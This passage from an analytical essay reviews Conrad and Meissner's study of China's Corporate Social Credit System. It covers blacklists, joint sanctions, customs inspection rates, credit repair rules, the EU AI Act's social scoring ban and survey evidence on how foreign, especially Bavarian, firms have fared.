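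Cheaper analysis would also add to a concern about confidentiality that Conrad and Meissner raised. They write that most of the data points companies hand over are harmless individually but together form an increasingly complete picture of the company. The pump maker's customs declarations, for example, show which parts it imports, its social insurance payments show how many people it employs, and its emissions readings show when the factory runs. A licence application may describe a new production line. Someone with all four records could estimate the company's output and costs, and perhaps guess what it plans to sell next year, even though none of the four offices asked for that information.

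Some filings are sensitive even on their own because they contain technical details or information about staff. Conrad and Meissner give no case in which an official misused combined data or passed it to a competitor, so for now this is a risk that follows from the system's design. The risk grows as the government improves data-sharing, because the poor sharing that let offenders escape sanctions also kept companies' records apart.

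### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025. Legal writers, including Kuo, have discussed the ban alongside China's system since the Act was a draft. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, but Article 5 of the final Act also covers private firms.

The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify "natural persons or groups of persons" over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A natural person is a human being, while a company is a legal person. The ban therefore does not cover an authority that rates a company on its taxes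 or emissions, even if the company loses a contract in an unrelated field because of the rating.

The line is less clear when a company's rating depends partly on the people who run it, as China's tax rating does. If an AI system in Europe scored managers on their private conduct and the score harmed them in an unrelated setting, the ban could apply, whatever the operator called the rating.

Even then, the ban would apply only if the software counted as AI. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and China's table of tax points is such a rule. A European authority could copy that table, apply it automatically to every company and stay outside the ban on both grounds. Any limits would have to come from other European laws, such as those on data protection and fair administrative procedure.

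## What a bad record costs and what foreign firms were told to do

A company with a poor grade from one Chinese authority can expect closer supervision from that authority. It stands to lose much more if it is blacklisted, because other authorities may then penalise it too.

### From a bad record to a blacklist

According to the European Chamber's study, each authority in 2019 had its own rule for when a bad record led to a blacklist. Customs blacklisted every company it rated distrusted. The study is inconsistent on tax. Conrad and Meissner write in one passage that blacklisting depended on the reasons for the bad grade, and in another that the tax blacklist was equivalent to a D. The first version is more plausible, since a company can get a D by filing late often enough. For many compliance records, the authorities had not made clear how many breaches within what period would put a company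 on a blacklist. An authority could blacklist a company at any time, without waiting for the yearly rating.

Joint sanctions are based on agreements between ministries, called memoranda of understanding. By mid-2019 there were more than 50, each usually signed by 20 to 30 authorities. The signatories accept one another's judgement of a company and penalise it within their own fields. If a tax office in Hubei province blacklists a company, the 21 authorities that signed the tax agreement can act against it anywhere in China without investigating the tax offence themselves. For severe violations, the authorities can expel a company from a market for life, but only in fields of special public interest, such as environmental protection and work safety.

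Conrad and Meissner write that these penalties have a solid legal basis because the agreements draw on existing laws. That may be true of each penalty on its own, but it is less obvious that a land office should use its discretion against a company because of a customs offence.

### The customs rating

The study uses the customs rating to show what joint sanctions can involve. In the first half of 2019, the average inspection rate for imports and exports was 0.5 per cent for the best-rated companies, known as Authorised Economic Operators, and 98.12 per cent for distrusted companies. If the invented pump maker sent 200 consignments a year, customs would inspect about one at the lower rate and 196 at the higher. Customs also checks a distrusted company's trade documents and its claims for export tax rebates more closely. The study gives no inspection rate for companies with an average rating,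 so we cannot tell how much more often customs would inspect such a company if it became distrusted.

Other authorities then add their own penalties. Offices that issue business licences and environmental permits take the rating into account, and so do lenders. The foreign exchange regulator removes the company from its top class and controls its foreign exchange dealings more strictly. Public bodies can restrict the company's access to tenders or bar it completely. Its name also appears on public websites, where customers and investors can see it.

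Some penalties affect the legal representative, the person who acts for the company in law. If the company ignores a court order to pay customs duties or fines, the representative faces limits on travel by air and in higher-class railway sleepers. The distrusted rating alone restricts the representative's purchases of property and some kinds of insurance. Representatives also usually cannot take on the same role at another company while the blacklisting lasts.

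Every other agreement on joint sanctions included a customs downgrade, so if the tax authorities blacklisted a company, it would also lose its status as an Authorised Economic Operator. For an exporter, that loss could be one of the most expensive results of a tax offence. A bad customs rating, however, directly lowered only the company's foreign exchange class.

In 2019 authorities applied only part of this, mainly because many records never reached them. Authorities had refused permits to some companies that Sinolytics worked with, and these companies did not always know that a bad rating was the reason. Some found out only by talking to the authority. Conrad and Meissner expected the sanctions to work significantly better by the end of that year. In January 2024 Sinolytics was more cautious. It wrote in a Table.Media briefing, *Corporate social credit system affects more and more companies*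 (2024), that joint sanctions were still fragmented and that the full effect of a blacklisting varied widely from company to company.

### Limits on blacklists and penalties

SAMR, the market regulator, criticized its own first blacklist rules, which had applied since 2016, in the notes to its draft *Measures for the List of Serious Violations and Dishonesty* (2019). The criteria were questionable, the penalties were out of proportion to the offence, the punishment lasted too long and the procedure for credit repair was incomplete, according to the notes.

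In December 2020 the State Council's General Office issued guidance on how authorities should restrain dishonest companies and people. Citing this guidance, the NDRC and other departments drew up the *National Basic List of Penalties for Dishonesty* (2021), with 14 permitted measures in three classes:

- Public bodies may reduce a company's or person's rights or add to their duties, for example by restricting market entry, senior posts or travel abroad.
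- Public bodies may also use "management measures", such as closer supervision or refusing subsidies and awards.
- Other organisations, such as banks and credit agencies, may lend more cautiously or include the record in their reports.

The NDRC and the central bank issued a new edition of the list in March 2025. A newer edition, again with 14 measures, replaced it in April 2026, as GMT8 Press reported. In 2021 public bodies could not impose any penalty for dishonesty outside the list. By 2025, according to the official notes to that edition, the limit was worded as a ban on measures outside the list that reduce rights or add duties. The 2021 and 2025 editions both allow exceptions provided for by a law, an administrative regulation or a policy document from the central leadership, so the list restrains local governments and individual ministries much more than it restrains Beijing.

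The classes also obscure some of the burden of a bad record. The clearest burden in the study is an inspection rate of 98 per cent, which seems to fall under closer supervision, a class that officially does not reduce a company's rights.

SAMR's final blacklist rules of 2021 set stricter conditions for listing a company. The offence had to be serious and normally had to have resulted in a relatively heavy penalty, such as an aggravated fine or the loss of a licence. Officials had to weigh intent, frequency and harm, and they could not list a company that proved it had not acted deliberately. They had to inform the company beforehand and give reasons in their decision, and county and city offices needed the consent of the office above them. A company could ask for an administrative review or go to court.

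The pump maker, which the Wuxi regulator fined for a misleading advertisement, would probably have stayed off this list. The rules explicitly covered false advertising only for goods and services that affect consumers' life and health. But the company could not have been certain, because the rules also had a catch-all category for other serious disruptions of the market.

SAMR revised the rules again, effective 15 July 2026. The office that investigates a case now passes it to the credit supervision office, which makes the entry, according to LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026). Serious fraud in the information a company publishes about itself became a ground for listing. People's Daily (2026) reported further new grounds, including unlicensed bulk transport of certain liquid foods by road.

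Other regulators are still adding rules of this kind. In July 2026 the financial regulator issued a framework for blacklisting severe violators for three years, which takes effect in October, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). From January 2027 the NDRC's *Interim Measures for Credit Management in Tendering and Bidding* (2026) will govern credit records in public tenders, covering bidders, the organisations that invite bids, their agents and the experts who judge the bids.

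China still has no national law for the system as a whole. NPC Observer's tracking page for the draft, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The April revision of the national legislature's 2026 work plan schedules 34 bills for review and names others for preparation, but a social credit law is not among them. The plan leaves room for extra bills, so the legislature could still take it up. For now, companies depend on limits that the State Council and ministries can change without a legislative vote.

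### Getting a record removed

When the study appeared, the NDRC had just opened an online service for credit repair. To repair its record, a company had to correct its mistake, apply, promise in writing to obey the law and accept supervision, and in some cases prove that it had attended credit training. It usually could not apply until the entry had been public for a minimum period, which Conrad and Meissner expected to range from three months to five years. Some entries, such as those for fraud or threats to public safety, were permanent. A company that thought an entry was wrong could object within 30 days, ask for an administrative review or sue.

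The NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* (2025), in force since 1 April 2026, give companies a right to credit repair unless a law or central policy document rules it out. The study describes a repair procedure that stops a negative entry from appearing online. The new measures also require the national platform to stop sharing the record with ministries, local governments and private credit services, and require authorities to update the company's ratings and lift the related penalties. This matters because a record removed from a website can still harm a company if a licensing office keeps a copy.

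SAMR has its own *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair in Market Regulation* (2025), in force since 25 December 2025, which cover fines, bad inspection results and blacklist entries in its company register. SAMR, too, must lift its restrictions once it has repaired a record.

Earlier experience is a reason to wait for evidence that this works. Serrano Oswald, Selmanovic and colleagues (2022) found in *Techno-Regulation in China* that Bavarian companies had trouble removing negative records even after quickly fixing the problem. Most of the companies they interviewed did not know how to remove one.

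### The advice to companies

Conrad and Meissner tell companies to first identify every rating that applies to them, down to the individual requirements. Companies should then compare these requirements with their own practices and close the gaps, choosing among possible changes by cost and benefit. A missed deadline may need only a better internal procedure, while other gaps require a reorganisation or a decision by top management. Companies should then keep monitoring the rules and their own entries in the public databases.

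Conrad and Meissner also advise companies to put precise questions to the authorities. A company should find the office responsible, cite the exact provision and ask its question in concrete technical terms. Companies could get technical details changed this way, such as a requirement to hand over sensitive data, and business associations could combine the requests of many members. Conrad and Meissner acknowledge that no company, however large, will change the principles of the system.

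This is sensible advice, and much of it would apply to any complicated body of regulation. It also describes work that Sinolytics sells. A large company can give the work to a compliance department, but a small one may have nobody to read several hundred documents. Serrano Oswald and colleagues found in their interviews that some larger companies had teams that regularly audited whatever affected their records, while smaller ones often struggled to understand the system, and some thought they were too small to interest the authorities. Many interviewees stressed the importance of good contacts with local officials. Conrad and Meissner also recommended such contacts, although they expected the system to leave less room for bargaining over inspections.

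### Business partners and managers

Most requirements concern a company's own conduct, which it can change, but some ratings also depend on its suppliers and service providers. In a few cases that Sinolytics examined, authorities warned companies that a business partner had a poor rating and that their own rating, for instance with customs, would suffer if they did not monitor the partner closely. Most of these companies had not known about the risk.

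Conrad and Meissner could not say how far this duty went, because the rules did not clearly define "business partner". A manufacturer can check its 20 most important suppliers against the public databases, but checking every haulier and subcontractor would be much harder. In 2021 only a few of the Bavarian interviewees used the system to check partners, though most were considering it.

Managers' personal records raise a different problem. In the study's foreword, Wuttke writes that European companies may have to consider monitoring individual employees' behavior, which many regard as taboo. Conrad and Meissner wanted the authorities to clarify which "responsible personnel" counted. Under the published rules, a narrower check than Wuttke feared seems to be enough. The records that matter most concern taxes, unpaid court orders and companies the person has run before. A company can check these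 before it appoints a legal representative, without monitoring anyone's private life.

SAMR's 2019 draft would have allowed it to blacklist individuals directly responsible for a company's offence, but the 2021 rules allowed this only where a law, regulation or central policy document provided for it.

### How foreign firms have fared

Conrad and Meissner thought the system could make competition fairer for foreign companies, because the same requirements apply to everyone and many international companies already have strong compliance departments. They added that this might be too optimistic, because inspections could be selective and some requirements might be harder for foreign companies to meet.

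Serrano Oswald and colleagues provide some of the evidence that the study lacked. They identified 193 Bavarian companies with subsidiaries in China, found the Chinese names of 170 and looked up each one on the CreditChina website. Of these, 136 (80 per cent) were on a red list, the official term for a list of companies with good records, nearly all because they had an A rating for tax. Fifteen companies, or about 9 per cent, had received administrative penalties between 2018 and 2020, mostly for environmental or health and safety offences. One large company was penalised for using words such as "excellent" and "national" in its advertising. The researchers found none of the 170 on a blacklist.

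These numbers are reassuring, but they have limits. The researchers had no comparison group of Chinese companies, so they could not test whether foreigners received equal treatment. Most of the Bavarian companies were large, and the red-list entries went back as far as 2012, which makes 80 per cent a poor match for the 14.4 per cent of all businesses that got an A in the single year 2026. CreditChina also held only about 60 per cent of the information in local regulators' databases, so some penalties were probably missing. Even with complete data, finding no cases among 170 companies would be compatible with a true blacklisting rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. (At that rate, a random sample of this size would contain no cases one time in twenty.)

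The survey did find differences between provinces. Regulators in Jiangsu, where 36 of the companies were based, seemed more active than those in Shanghai, which had 64. Regulators in Beijing and Guangdong seemed less active still. A foreign company could therefore face stricter enforcement than a competitor elsewhere in China, even if every province treated foreign and Chinese companies alike.

The researchers also interviewed nine of the companies and a consultancy in Beijing in the summer of 2021. Most companies thought the system helped increase transparency, reduce corruption and make competition fairer, though they worried that local authorities might abuse it. Most were not aware of any major effect from a good or bad entry. This fits the evidence that authorities applied joint sanctions unevenly, but companies may also have been affected without realizing it because nobody explained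 the connection.

The 2024 Sinolytics briefing reports signs of a significant rise in blacklistings in 2023, but it cautions that the available data were limited and gives no totals. The blacklisted companies included state-owned and private firms, such as the large Wanda Group. In August 2023 SAMR put the Swiss lift manufacturer Schindler on a list of companies that had kept offending despite repeated penalties. The case shows that well-known foreign companies are not exempt, but one case is not enough to tell whether SAMR treats them more harshly than Chinese ones.

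### Use in trade conflicts

Conrad and Meissner also warned that SAMR's 2019 draft would turn the Corporate Social Credit System into a tool for trade conflicts. They listed three of the draft's grounds for blacklisting, which were endangering national or public interests, infringing customers' rights, and using methods such as fraud, coercion or standard contract terms. The Ministry of Commerce had named similar conduct in May 2019, when it announced an Unreliable Entity List during a trade conflict. A month later, the American delivery company FedEx faced an accusation of infringing customers' rights.

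In the draft, however, these are parts of a single ground, the twentieth of 36. It would have applied only if a company had used such methods to harm national, public or consumer interests, with serious consequences and a very bad effect on society, and the market regulator had penalised it for doing so. The study leaves out the conditions about severity and the penalty, which makes the ground look easier to use than it was. "National interests" is still a vague phrase, and the study's concern about it was reasonable. SAMR dropped this ground from the final rules of 2021.

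For trade retaliation, China has instead used the separate Unreliable Entity List, run by the Ministry of Commerce. In February 2023 the ministry listed Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary over arms sales to Taiwan, and in February 2025 it added the clothing group PVH and the biotechnology company Illumina. Neither the Bavarian survey nor the Sinolytics briefing describes a company that was put on a social credit blacklist because of a trade dispute.

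The government has since gained further tools of this kind. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) describes two new sets of State Council regulations, one on supply chain security and one on foreign laws that China considers improperly applied outside their own territory. Under the second, the government can take countermeasures against companies that help carry out such foreign measures, and against their affiliates and staff. Because these powers are so direct, the government has less need to use a blacklist meant for unsafe food or fake medicines for other purposes.

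Officials could also put pressure on a foreign company without blacklisting it. During a dispute, they could inspect it more often and penalise real but minor breaches that they would otherwise ignore. The resulting records would look like ordinary enforcement, and outsiders could detect the pattern only by comparing them with the records of similar Chinese companies.
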